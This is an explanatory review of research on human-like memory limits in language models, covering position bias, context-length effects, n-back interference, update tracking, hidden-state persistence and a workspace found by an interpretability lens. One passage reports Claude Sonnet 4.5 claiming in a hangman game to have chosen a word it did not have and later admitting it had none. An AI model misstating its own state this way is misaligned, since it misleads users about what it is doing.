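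Position effects are much smaller in current models, at least on short inputs. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 documents and placed the one containing the answer at each of five positions. The table shows the percentage-point difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions for models answering without extended reasoning.

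| Model | English | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Most of the models' accuracy still followed a slight U-shape across document positions. The accuracy of DeepSeek's models varied less with position when they reasoned at length before answering. But Li and colleagues chose the other 19 documents at random, which probably made the right one easy to spot, and 20 documents fill only a small part of a modern context window.

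The effect of position in longer inputs varies between studies. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose promising materials from a long list and picked almost nothing after the first 100 entries. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that large models reading natural text usually do better with material near the end of the input, with at least one exception. Zahn and Chana found that Claude recalled drug facts no worse from the middle of the input, perhaps because each question matched exactly one fact. People remember the start and end of even a short word list better than the middle, but in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) a model recognised the words perfectly at every position in a 12-word list.

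Position can matter even when there is almost nothing to remember. Li and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions with four short options. When they moved the correct answer from A to B, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell by 56.9 points in one setting. This drop could reflect a preference for option A rather than a failure to remember option B.

### Length without loss of information

A long prompt can lower accuracy even when the model finds the information it needs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting the information for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. In a separate run, the model was asked to copy out the problem, and retrieval counted as successful only if every token was right.

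Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens with essays as filler, but its accuracy in solving them still fell by 24.2%.

A cognitive-load explanation would be that the essays take up capacity the model needs for the problem. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. One task listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. With 30,000 masked tokens in the prompt, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47%. On programming problems, it fell from 57.3% to 7.3%.

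Masked tokens receive no attention, so they cannot draw attention away from the problem. But they do change the distance between the problem and the question, which alters the attention scores through the position encoding. Du and colleagues suggest that training leaves models worse at handling some positions than others. Cognitive load theory does not predict that someone who can recite a problem word for word will get it wrong because dozens of blank pages separate it from the question.

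Distance is probably not the whole explanation. When Du and colleagues put the spaces before the problem, keeping the problem and question together, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral 7B up to 17. But the models could attend to the spaces in that test. None of the experiments removed both the extra distance and the filler that models could attend to, so "length alone" in the paper's title slightly overstates the evidence.

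The effect was smaller in the larger commercial models. GPT-4o added the variables perfectly with up to 30,000 spaces in the prompt. Its score on school maths problems fell by 7 points, while Gemini 2.0's rose. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be less affected.

Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem in a new, shorter prompt that contained only the copy. On maths problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

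### Decay and fatigue

In theories of human memory, decay means that a memory weakens as time passes. A stored context does not decay this way. If a user replies on Monday to a conversation from Friday, the software either still has the keys and values in its cache or recomputes them from the same text. Position encoding can reduce the attention weight on a distant token, but the reduction depends on the number of tokens in between, not on elapsed time. An attention head can still give a distant token a high weight if its key matches the query closely.

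Some other designs have a form of decay. Mamba, a language model that does not use attention, compresses everything it has read into a hidden state of fixed size, which it updates with each token. If every update kept 90% of the old state, a token's contribution would shrink to about 12% of its original size after 20 more tokens. This decay depends on the number of tokens read, not on elapsed time. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) attributes the model's recency effect to this kind of decay.

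Fatigue is a decline in performance after sustained effort, which rest can reverse. A transformer uses the same weights and layers for its 100,000th token as for its 100th, and they don't wear out. One way to check this is to paste the whole conversation into a new session. A tired person might perform better after a break, but the model would give the same probabilities as before, apart from small rounding differences.

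Long sessions can still go wrong because the effects of length and position matter more as the text grows, and earlier mistakes stay in the window, where the model can attend to them. When the window is nearly full, the software often replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction.

Zahn and Chana had Claude summarise 2,000 drug facts in about 3,000 characters and then asked it about individual facts. It answered 40% correctly and said it lacked the information for the rest. The summary had only about 1.5 characters per fact, so heavy losses were inevitable, but the 40% retention is harder to explain.

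Their other test is closer to ordinary use. They placed 20 project rules, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three, in a simulated 88-turn conversation. After one round of compaction 91% of the rules remained, after two 62%, and after three 46%. The model kept working with no sign of uncertainty and broke the rules it had lost. Pasting the rules into the prompt again would restore them but a rest would not, so the problem is unlike tiredness, although a user might mistake it for that.

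## Recall errors under interference: the n-back task

The n-back task involves comparing the latest letter in a sequence with the one n places back. Many language models, like people, do worse as n grows, even though every letter stays in the model's context window. Researchers have traced the computation behind this limit in more detail than for any other human-like limit in language models.

### A capacity of three

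Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 sequences of 24 letters, one letter at a time. Each sequence had 8 matches and 16 non-matches. They scored the answers with

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real matches that the model reports as matches. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it reports as matches. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.25) is −0.674. Someone who catches 6 of the 8 matches and gives 4 false alarms on the 16 non-matches has a hit rate of 75%, a false-alarm rate of 25% and a d′ of about 1.35. Someone who answers "match" at random on a quarter of the letters has a rate of 25% for both and a d′ of 0, although 58% of their answers are right.

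GPT-3.5's d′ fell sharply as n rose, to around 1 at n = 3. Gong and colleagues had set the cut-off for capacity at 1, so they concluded that the model's working-memory capacity was about three, "strikingly similar" to that of people. They took their human scores from an earlier experiment by other researchers. The cut-off is also fairly arbitrary, since a person with a d′ of 1 and no bias towards either answer still detects 69% of the matches.

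The decline remained when Gong and colleagues told the model after each letter whether its last answer was right. It also appeared in a spatial version, in which the model had to compare the positions of an X in a grid. The model did better with larger grids, and Gong and colleagues suggest this is because the positions interfere with each other less. An X that moves around 49 squares returns to a recent square less often than one that moves around nine, so the model has fewer chances to confuse positions.

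### Doing the wrong task

A model that scores low on the 3-back task may not have been attempting that task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) used the same sequences but asked each model to name the letter it was comparing with the current one. A correct 2-back answer might be "k and t are different". The table shows how often models named the right letter.

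| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen's answers on the 2-back and 3-back tasks were almost always correct answers to the 1-back task. Hu and Lewis tried to train the model as an experimenter would train a person, with short examples and feedback after each attempt, but in ten attempts it never got two in a row right. An experimenter would conclude that a person who performed this way had misunderstood the instructions.

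Gemma usually started with the right task and drifted to another. On the 2-back task, its answers fitted 1-back better than 2-back from about halfway through the sequence. Hu and Lewis suspected that it was copying its own mistakes, so they filled its earlier turns with 1-back answers. The more 1-back answers they added, the more often Gemma gave them afterwards.

Llama 3.1 70B still named the right letter 57% of the time on the 10-back task. It correctly answered "identical" or "different" 72% of the time, but this higher figure doesn't show better performance, because a model that always answered "different" would score 67%. When the prompt began with worked examples of every task from 1-back to 10-back, Llama's accuracy rose to 72% for naming the letter and 85% for answering "identical" or "different".

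So GPT-3.5's capacity of three was at least partly due to its failure to keep doing the right task. But Llama was clearly doing the right task and its accuracy still fell as n grew, so that decline must have another cause.

### Two explanations

Suppose n = 2 and the sequence ends K, T, R, K. The final K should be compared with the T, but the K three places back is a lure that can lead both models and people to wrongly answer "match".

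One explanation is that the model's attention isn't precise enough to single out the target. An attention head's weights add up to one, so every other position takes some weight from the target. If the target's attention score is 3 higher than each of the other 23 positions' scores, its weight is 1/(1 + 23e⁻³), or about 47%. If it is 5 higher, its weight is about 87%. A head that can't clearly separate neighbouring positions gives some of the target's weight to the letter beside it, and the model can then retrieve the wrong letter.

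Gong and Zhang (2024) proposed this precision account in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, after training small transformers on the n-back task. For each n, they trained 50 models with one layer and a single attention head. During training, attention gradually concentrated on the position n places back, and accuracy was higher where that position received more attention. As n grew, the entropy of the attention weights rose and accuracy fell. All the sequences were 24 letters long, so length can't explain the higher entropy. But most of the transformers with more heads or a second layer scored over 95% on every task up to 3-back, so the account might not apply to full-sized models.

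Hu and Lewis's results also count against this account. In one sequence, an attention head in Qwen 2 72B gave the correct letter an average of 72% of its attention, as the account predicts for a model that does the task well. No head in Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct letter more than 9%, yet Llama did better on the task. Hu and Lewis could not explain the difference.

The rival explanation is that attention finds the target but the content of other letters corrupts the decision. The residual stream at one position sums contributions from many heads and layers, so it can contain traces of several letters. In the example, a trace of the earlier K could push the model towards "match" even though a head had correctly picked out T. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) found overlapping representations of this kind in a range of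 models. They report that successful recall depends on suppressing the irrelevant items, and that performance improved when they suppressed some of the content themselves. They also trained a two-layer transformer to do working-memory tasks perfectly, so the limit is not inherent to the transformer design.

### Where attention goes when a model is wrong

Both explanations predict more errors on lures, so scores alone can't show which is right. Gong, one of the researchers behind the precision account, tested it against the interference account in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (October 2026). The study used 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters.

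Each prompt had a short instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence with one letter per line. Gong measured whether the model gave a higher probability to the symbol for "match" or "no match". The prompt already included the correct answers for all earlier letters, so a model could not drift by copying its own mistakes. Gong also checked which m-back task best fitted each model's answers. This differed from the assigned task in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at n = 4 or above.

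Median d′ fell from 2.57 at n = 1 to 0.91 at n = 4 and 0.52 at n = 6. At n = 2, models answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures one place away from the target and 4% of other non-matches.

To find the attention heads that matter for the task, Gong then ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the target letter, so that one was a match and the other was not, and copied a single head's output from the first run into the second. A head matters if this moves the second answer towards the first. Usually one head had a much larger effect than the others, and at n = 2 it accounted for 16% to 73% of the difference between the two runs.

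The precision account predicts that when a model misses a match, its attention has gone to the wrong place. Gong checked whether the five most important heads gave the target's line at least as much attention as the lines just before and after it. For the median model, the heads failed this check on only 16% of misses at n = 2, 7% at n = 3 and 8% at n = 4. On another 41–57% of misses, the heads attended to the target but their outputs already pointed to the wrong answer. On the remaining 27–43%, their outputs pointed to the right answer but later layers lost it.

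Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, is an exception to those medians. Its heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses at n = 2 and 51% at n = 3. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five may be less informative about them. The test is also lenient, because a head passes if it attends more to the target than to its two neighbours, even if it gives most of its attention to another line. The claim that the heads attend to the target is therefore well supported for most of the smaller models but not for the largest.

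On 91–96% of lure errors, by contrast, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target. This doesn't necessarily support the precision account, because the heads appear to attend to the current letter wherever it occurred earlier, which on a lure trial is the lure's line. Even on non-matches that the models got right, the heads favoured the target's line only about a quarter of the time. So attending to the lure is normal, and the mistake is to treat it as a match. To avoid that, the model needs to work out how far back the letter was.

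### Information the answer does not use

Gong used probes to test whether the models' activations distinguished real matches from lures. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. The input here was the residual stream at the current letter.

Gong scored each probe by how often it rated a random match above a random lure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' own preference for "match", measured the same way, scored a median of 0.63 at n = 2 and 0.58 at n = 3, while the probes scored 1.00 and 0.98 at the best layer. The probes also correctly identified 95% of the lures that the median model had mistaken for matches at n = 2, and 86% at n = 3.

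The probes could not do this from the model's first-layer input, which contains only the current letter, so later layers must have computed the distance. The information was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so Gong had to change the activations to learn what affects the answer.

### Sharper attention against less interference

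Sharpening attention helped little, though it should reduce the errors if blurred attention causes them. Median d′ rose by only 0.05 when Gong divided the attention scores of the three most important heads by a number below one, which widens the gaps between scores. Dividing by 0.67, for example, turns a gap of 2 into about 3, so a position that had 7 times the weight of another has about 20 times as much. When Gong adjusted every head at once, slightly flatter attention gave the best results in 19 of 30 cases and sharper attention in two.

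To reduce interference, Gong first found the directions in the residual stream that encode letter identity by averaging the activations for each of the 20 letters. For each answer, Gong then halved the activations' component along these directions at every earlier letter except the target, in every layer. This preserved information about where the other letters were but weakened information about which letters they were.

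Median d′ rose by 0.60, and d′ increased in 42 of 43 combinations of model and n. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. In Pythia 1B at n = 2, the false-alarm rate fell from 21% to 7%, while the hit rate fell only from 90% to 88%. Removing an equally large random set of directions had no effect, and removing the target letter's own component lowered d′ by 1.54. Gong also tried a version of Xiong and colleagues' narrower intervention, which raised d′ by only 0.11.

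A simple model explains why the two interventions differ so much. Suppose the model adds up evidence for "match" and compares the total with a threshold. Let S be the difference in average evidence between matches and non-matches when no other letters interfere. Lures push non-matches towards "match", which changes this difference by a negative amount β. The other letters also make the evidence vary, with standard deviation σ_D, and everything else adds variation σ_z. If an experimenter removes a fraction α of the other letters' content, then

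d′ = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²)

With S = 2, β = −0.5, σ_D = 0.8 and σ_z = 0.6, d′ is 1.5 when nothing is removed. Removing half of the interfering content raises it to 2.43, because the lures have less influence and the evidence varies less. If sharpening a few heads removes only 5% of the content, because those heads already attended mostly to the target and other heads supplied the rest, d′ rises only to 1.57.

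These numbers are only an illustration, and Gong didn't derive the model from the networks' weights. The model also wrongly predicts that removing all the interfering content helps most. Doing so raised median d′ by 0.46, less than removing half did.

The gain of 0.60 is weaker evidence against the precision account than it looks. Gong had to know which letter was the target to blur only the others, so the intervention supplied part of the solution. Blurring the other letters would also help a model that was partly attending to them. The stronger evidence is that sharpening had so little effect and that most models missed matches even when they attended to the right place. Sharpening is a poor test for lures, since it would only make a head that already attends to the lure focus on it more.

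The interference account also explains the errors better than their increase with n. If growing interference caused the decline, removing it should help more as n rises, but the median gain from removing it was 0.59 at n = 2, 0.71 at n = 3 and 0.44 at n = 4. With interference removed, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 1.60 to 3.38 at n = 3, which is better than the 2.42 it scored at n = 2 with interference present, but it reached only 2.05 at n = 4.

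### Why one layer is not enough

Gong also trained 300 single-layer transformers, the kind of model for which the precision account was first proposed. Their d′ fell from 2.67 at n = 1 to 2.15 at n = 6, but a simple loss of precision didn't explain the fall even in these models, because how well the attention scores separated neighbouring positions predicted neither d′ nor errors on lures.

A single attention layer without a residual stream only produces a weighted average of letters, which makes matches hard to detect. If the layer always gives equal weight to the current letter and the target, and each letter adds a fixed amount to the evidence for "match", then AA and BB together produce exactly as much evidence as AB and BA together, because each set contains two As and two Bs. No threshold can put both matching pairs above both mismatched ones. When Gong fixed the attention in this way,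 d′ dropped to about zero, however accurately the head located the target. The model can detect a match only if its attention weights change when the letters are the same.

A second layer solves the problem because the first layer can copy the target letter into the current position and the second can then compare the two letters directly. With two layers and a residual stream, d′ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 at every n. The models in Gong's main experiment had 6 to 48 layers, more than enough for the task. Their limit must come from what they learned in training, which included few n-back sequences, if any.

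These results cover one task with letters, in models of up to 14 billion parameters that had to answer immediately. Models can do much better when they write more before answering. When Hu and Lewis had models list the last two or three letters before each answer, even the weakest model improved greatly. Hu and Lewis did not count this as the same test, because people have no time to recite the list between letters. The n-back prompt that Wang and colleagues used asked only about the letter one place back, so it did not test larger n.

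### Old values and new ones

In psychology, proactive interference occurs when earlier material disrupts memory for later material, as when someone who has just changed a password keeps typing the old one. In retroactive interference, later material disrupts memory for earlier material, as when the person can no longer remember the old password.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested proactive interference with lists of changing values. A list might pair "visual art" with Braque, then "tools" with plunger, then "visual art" with Pollock. The full version had 46 categories, each updated between 3 and 400 times in mixed order. The model then had to give the latest value of each category. The prompt named the categories and specified that the last value was wanted, so the model did not need to search for an obscure fact.

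Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 4 to 8 updates lowered it about as much as going from 200 to 400. Larger models declined more slowly, but the size of the context window made no significant difference. With few updates, the wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest one. As the number of updates grew, they came from much earlier in the list, and eventually some had never appeared in it.

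The shape of the decline depended on the order of the updates. When Wang and Sun presented the updates in sequence instead of mixing the categories, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a point that differed between models, then collapsed. The straight-line decline is therefore not a general law of memory in language models.

More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed list and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% right with two categories and under 5% with 46. The length of the list can't explain this drop, but the model also had to produce many more answers. Accuracy also fell steeply with longer values, and every model scored below 40% when each value was ten words instead of one. Wang and Sun compare this to people's difficulty in remembering long words, but it may have a simpler cause, since a model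 that got each word right 90% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

Wang and Sun also told models to forget the earlier updates or to focus on the latest ones. In notes inserted in the list, they told models that most of the earlier values were out of date. Accuracy barely improved. People can use such instructions, according to psychological research that Wang and Sun cite.

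They say that people do well on the same kind of task, and that their accuracy levels off after a certain amount of interference instead of falling to zero. For this plateau they cite a 2009 study by Oberauer and Vockenberg, who suggest that people actively disconnect an old value from its category before storing a new one. Few people could keep track of 46 changing categories at all, so it is safer to treat the plateau as a finding from similar tasks than as a matched comparison.

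In a later experiment, Chattaraj and Raj (2026, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*) gave 39 models lists of the same kind, with up to 300 values per category, and asked for the first value as well as the last. Average accuracy on the last value fell from 94% with three values to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value was still 96% with 50 values but fell to 25% with 300. Every model did better overall on the first value, so old information disrupted recall of new information more than new information disrupted recall of old.

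People tested immediately on pairs of items usually show the opposite pattern, although Chattaraj and Raj take this from earlier research and note that it depends on the procedure. The models' advantage for first values is consistent with the causal mask favouring early tokens. The results don't fit the idea that a model has one general memory capacity, because scores for first and last values were only weakly correlated (r = 0.21), and larger models did better on first values but not reliably on last ones. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, ranked top on first values and 35th on last values.

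The gap between recall of first and last values varied greatly across models. On a combined score with a maximum of about 188, o1 got 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for last ones. Claude Opus 4.5 got 178.4 and 170.3, so a model can largely avoid the imbalance. At least one score, Llama 3.2 3B's, is hard to interpret as memory, because the model recalled none of the first values when there were three values per category but 76% of them when there were 300.

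### Theories of the human limit

Psychologists have three main kinds of theory about why human working memory is limited. In decay theories, memories fade unless people refresh them. In resource theories, people divide a limited supply of something, such as attention, among the items they are holding. In interference theories, items disrupt each other, particularly when they are similar. The psychologist Klaus Oberauer and his colleagues have developed an interference model.

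Decay can't explain a transformer's n-back errors, because its record of an earlier letter never changes. A resource theory is more plausible, since attention weights must add up to one. Gong and Zhang took their precision account from a related idea, that people need to control their attention to retain information despite interference. But if a shortage of attention weight were the main problem, sharpening should have helped more.

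Interference fits these errors best. In people, too, an error on a lure suggests that they remembered the letter but confused its position. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* argues more generally that interference during the manipulation of information can limit working memory even when everything is stored perfectly. If so, a system with a huge context window could still have a human-like limit.

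Retrieval also works somewhat similarly in people and language models. In one family of theories of sentence comprehension, people interpret a word by retrieving earlier words that have the needed features, and similar words compete. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference in Human Sentence* (2023) compares the needed features to an attention head's query and the earlier words' features to its keys. But GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so on this view it performs 144 retrievals at every word. In people, according to these theories, bringing even one item back into focus takes effort and can fail.

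A similar pattern of scores in people and models does not establish a similar cause. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) used language models with artificially limited memory to imitate people. When the researchers deleted statements from memory at random, the models matched people in overall accuracy and in how much interference lowered it, even though random deletion is not interference. However, the items that were hard for the models were not the same ones that were hard for people. People also accepted false statements, which all but the smallest models rarely did.

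It is reasonable to say that people and models have the same kind of limit if this means only that similar items compete when the system uses them, even though it still holds the right one. The similarity goes beyond behaviour, because when Gong reduced the competition inside the models, their answers improved. But this doesn't mean that models have a capacity of three or four items or use the same algorithm as people. People have to keep updating a short list, and they cannot avoid the limit by writing the list out or adding a second layer.

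Even the shared part is uncertain in humans. A person who falls for a lure may have retrieved the wrong letter, or retrieved the right one and misused it. Gong points out that behaviour alone can't show which. The experiment that separated these possibilities in models has no equivalent in people.

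## Information held without being written down

A perfect n-back score wouldn't show that a model had kept the letters in mind, because they stay in its context window. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, argue that a proper test of working memory should ask about something that never appears in the text, such as a number the model has thought of but not written down.

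### What carries over from one token to the next

A transformer keeps only the text and the cached keys and values from one token to the next. It has to recompute anything else.

The stored keys and values can contain information that does not appear in the text. Suppose a model reads "Think of a number" and its middle layers encode a 7 at the last word. An attention head at a later position could retrieve that 7, so a transformer has a place to store a number without writing it down.

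A model's stored keys and values are limited in two ways. First, a layer can use only what lower layers have computed, so a result that first appears in layer 60 is available to layer 61 and above at later positions, but never to layer 1. Only a written token goes back through the whole network. Second, the network's calculations are deterministic, since the only random step is the software's choice of each token. Two conversations with identical text therefore have the same stored keys and values, apart from rounding. A model's secret number would be the same each time a conversation was repeated, whereas a person might choose 3 one day and 8 the next.

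### Thinking of a number

Huang and colleagues asked models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, then added a fixed reply stating that the model had done so. They then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, using a separate conversation for each question and running each question 200 times.

Someone who has a number in mind and answers honestly will say yes to exactly one of the ten. The chances of a yes must therefore satisfy

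P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For example, a person who picks 7 half the time and 3 the other half says yes to each of those numbers in 50% of runs and never says yes to any other number.

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05 because they answered no to nearly every question. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, at 1.085, but probably by coincidence, since its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. A total of 2.18 means it answered yes about 73% of the time, averaged across the three numbers.

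A total of 1 doesn't prove that a model has a number in mind either. A model could have no number in mind, say yes to each of the ten questions 10% of the time, and still score 1. When Huang and colleagues made GPT-4o's choice of tokens much less random, it said yes to 7 in 89.5% of runs and the total was 0.985. The model could have settled on 7, or it could have only learned that people often choose 7.

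In a second game, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 runs. Huang and colleagues attribute these contradictions mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 runs when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings of size, weight and so on, so most of the failures probably had another cause.

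The main objection to these experiments is that nothing makes the model commit to a choice. Huang and colleagues themselves suggest that training doesn't explicitly reward keeping a hidden state. Models learn to predict text by people whose secret numbers they can't see. If a character in a story thinks of a number from 1 to 10 and a friend guesses 4, the most likely reply is no, and a model can predict that without choosing a number. The prompt did ask the model to choose, but the statement that it had chosen was scripted.

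The experiments are good evidence that these models, from 2024 and early 2025, don't usually pick a number and keep it. They don't support Huang and colleagues' stronger claim that the cause is a fundamental problem with the architecture. To test that claim, researchers would have to train a transformer on such games, reward it for consistent answers, and see whether it still failed.

The gap can affect ordinary use. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it had thought of a seven-letter word and accepted the guess "A". When the user asked it to be honest, it said it had no particular word. That admission is weak evidence about what was happening inside the model, but the conversation contained no word to keep its later answers consistent. A model can avoid this problem by writing the word in reasoning hidden from the user, as long as the software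 keeps that reasoning for later turns.

### Unwritten steps and the depth of the network

Huang and colleagues also tried a magic trick that changes the hidden numbers. They asked the model to think of four numbers, say 2 5 1 6, and repeat them to get 2 5 1 6 2 5 1 6. Moving the first number to the end and the next three into the middle leaves a 2 at both ends. The model then sets the first 2 aside. After several more moves and removals, only the other 2 is left. The model passes if it names the same number for the one set aside and the one left over.

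Of the 11 models with scores for answering without written steps, nine passed at most 8 of 150 trials. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, passed 39. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of thought, passed all 150, but success when a model can write its four numbers down doesn't show that it can hold them silently. Writing also lets a model do the trick's operations one at a time. Each operation starts from the result of the one before, and a transformer that answers at once has only a fixed number of layers in which to do them all.

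A simpler example separates this problem from the problem of choosing secret numbers. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under cup 1, and someone swaps the cups in these positions:

| Swap | Ball is now at |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 4 | 5 |
| 5 and 2 | 2 |

The order matters. If the same swaps happen in reverse, the ball ends at position 3.

A network that handled one swap per layer would run out of layers on a long list. It could instead merge swaps in parallel, with one round combining the first swap with the second and the third with the fourth, and the next round combining the results. Merging 64 swaps would then take six rounds instead of 64 steps. Longer lists still need more rounds, but the number of layers is fixed.

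A model that writes down each position as it goes ("3, 5, 5, 2") avoids this limit. It needs only the last position it wrote and the next swap to produce each new position, however long the list is.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much written steps add to what a transformer can compute. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can track anything with a fixed number of possible states, such as the position of the ball. A transformer that answers at once can't do this for inputs of every length, if a widely believed but unproved assumption in complexity theory is true. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that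 ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. These results concern idealised transformers with suitable weights, so they don't guarantee that training will produce a model that uses its written steps well.

### Keeping a running total

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested 18 models on keeping score. In one problem, Leo starts with 15 points, gets 2 from Carol, loses 2, then loses 3, and ends with 12. Each of the 60 main problems had three people and three, five or seven updates. Models had to reply with only the final number, in at most 16 tokens.

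They got 31.7% of these problems right, compared with 84.9% of problems with a single update. Accuracy kept falling on longer lists, to 0.8% with 100 updates. When Hou and colleagues allowed 512 tokens and asked for written steps, accuracy on the same 60 problems rose to 88.0%.

The scores of individual models show that the 31.7% is partly due to the reply limit. This table gives the number of correct answers out of 60. The middle column shows scores for the original instruction with the longer limit, with the last number in each reply taken as the answer.

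| Model | Number only, 16 tokens | Same instruction, 512 tokens | Written steps, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 56 | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 51 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 60 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The two Claude models hit the 16-token limit before finishing their replies to most or all of the problems. With a longer limit, they solved every problem correctly. Truncation can't explain the results on the longest lists, though. With 100 updates, 329 of the 360 replies contained exactly one number, and 326 of those were wrong.

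The depth limit doesn't necessarily explain this, because Leo's total, unlike the positions of the cups, is the same whatever order the updates come in. A network could in principle find all the changes to his score and add them in parallel, without computing each total in turn. The models seem not to have learned to do this reliably for long lists. Some can find the right numbers but can't update them. Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 of 60 questions correctly when all the updates applied to other people, but only 4 of 60 when they changed the scores it had to report. GPT-5.2 got all 60 right in both cases.

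Hou and colleagues point out that the updates stay visible in the prompt, so a correct answer doesn't show whether a model kept a running total or calculated the total at the end. Finding out would require examining the model's activations.

### A workspace inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for unwritten thoughts in the activations of Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, drawing on global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and makes a small selection of information available to all of them, which lets a person report that information and reason with it. The theory is about conscious access, but the researchers take no position on whether models experience anything.

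Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a model is disposed to say, now or later, even if it never says them. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens scores every token in the vocabulary with

scores = W J h

where h is the residual stream at one layer and W is the matrix that normally turns the final layer's vector into token scores. J is a matrix that describes how a small change in h alters the final vectors at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The averaging removes effects that are specific to one prompt. Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, and Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation that a few of these directions can make up the "J-space".

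In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither. So a model can have information in its activations that isn't in the text, at least when the prompt asks for it. But the request stayed in the context window, so the model could have redone the calculation at each token.

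Gurnee and colleagues also changed the contents of the J-space. When Sonnet had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Sonnet's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked in 70% of 50 similar prompts.

The lens also showed that steps the model doesn't write down use up layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top word was 21 about 71% of the way through the network. The next result, 42, came about 8% later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

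Estimates of capacity depend on what one counts. About 25 token directions were typically active at once, but several of them could belong to one idea. Gurnee and colleagues therefore had the model read lists of 80 words and checked which were among the top 25 lens words after each comma. With unrelated words, about six of those already read were present counting all the layers together, and only one or two in any single layer. The number stayed the same as the list grew. With 80 words from one category, nearly all were present after the first few, including words the model hadn't yet read, so the model was probably representing the category rather than each word. When the category changed, words from the old one disappeared after the model had read a few new words.

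The figure of six unrelated words, or one or two per layer, is close enough to Cowan's four chunks to compare, but it depends on counting only the top 25 lens words. A word that drops out also isn't lost, because attention can fetch it from an earlier position. Sonnet had difficulty with a multi-step sum in the J-space while holding another concept there, which is a better sign of a shared limit.

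Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces replies from invited experts. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the version of global workspace theory that Gurnee and colleagues used. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the result a landmark but doubt that the workspace has the same limits as a person's. They say 25 concepts seems high compared with the three or four usually estimated for people, but suspect that the method inflated the number. They describe the later interference with arithmetic as moderate.

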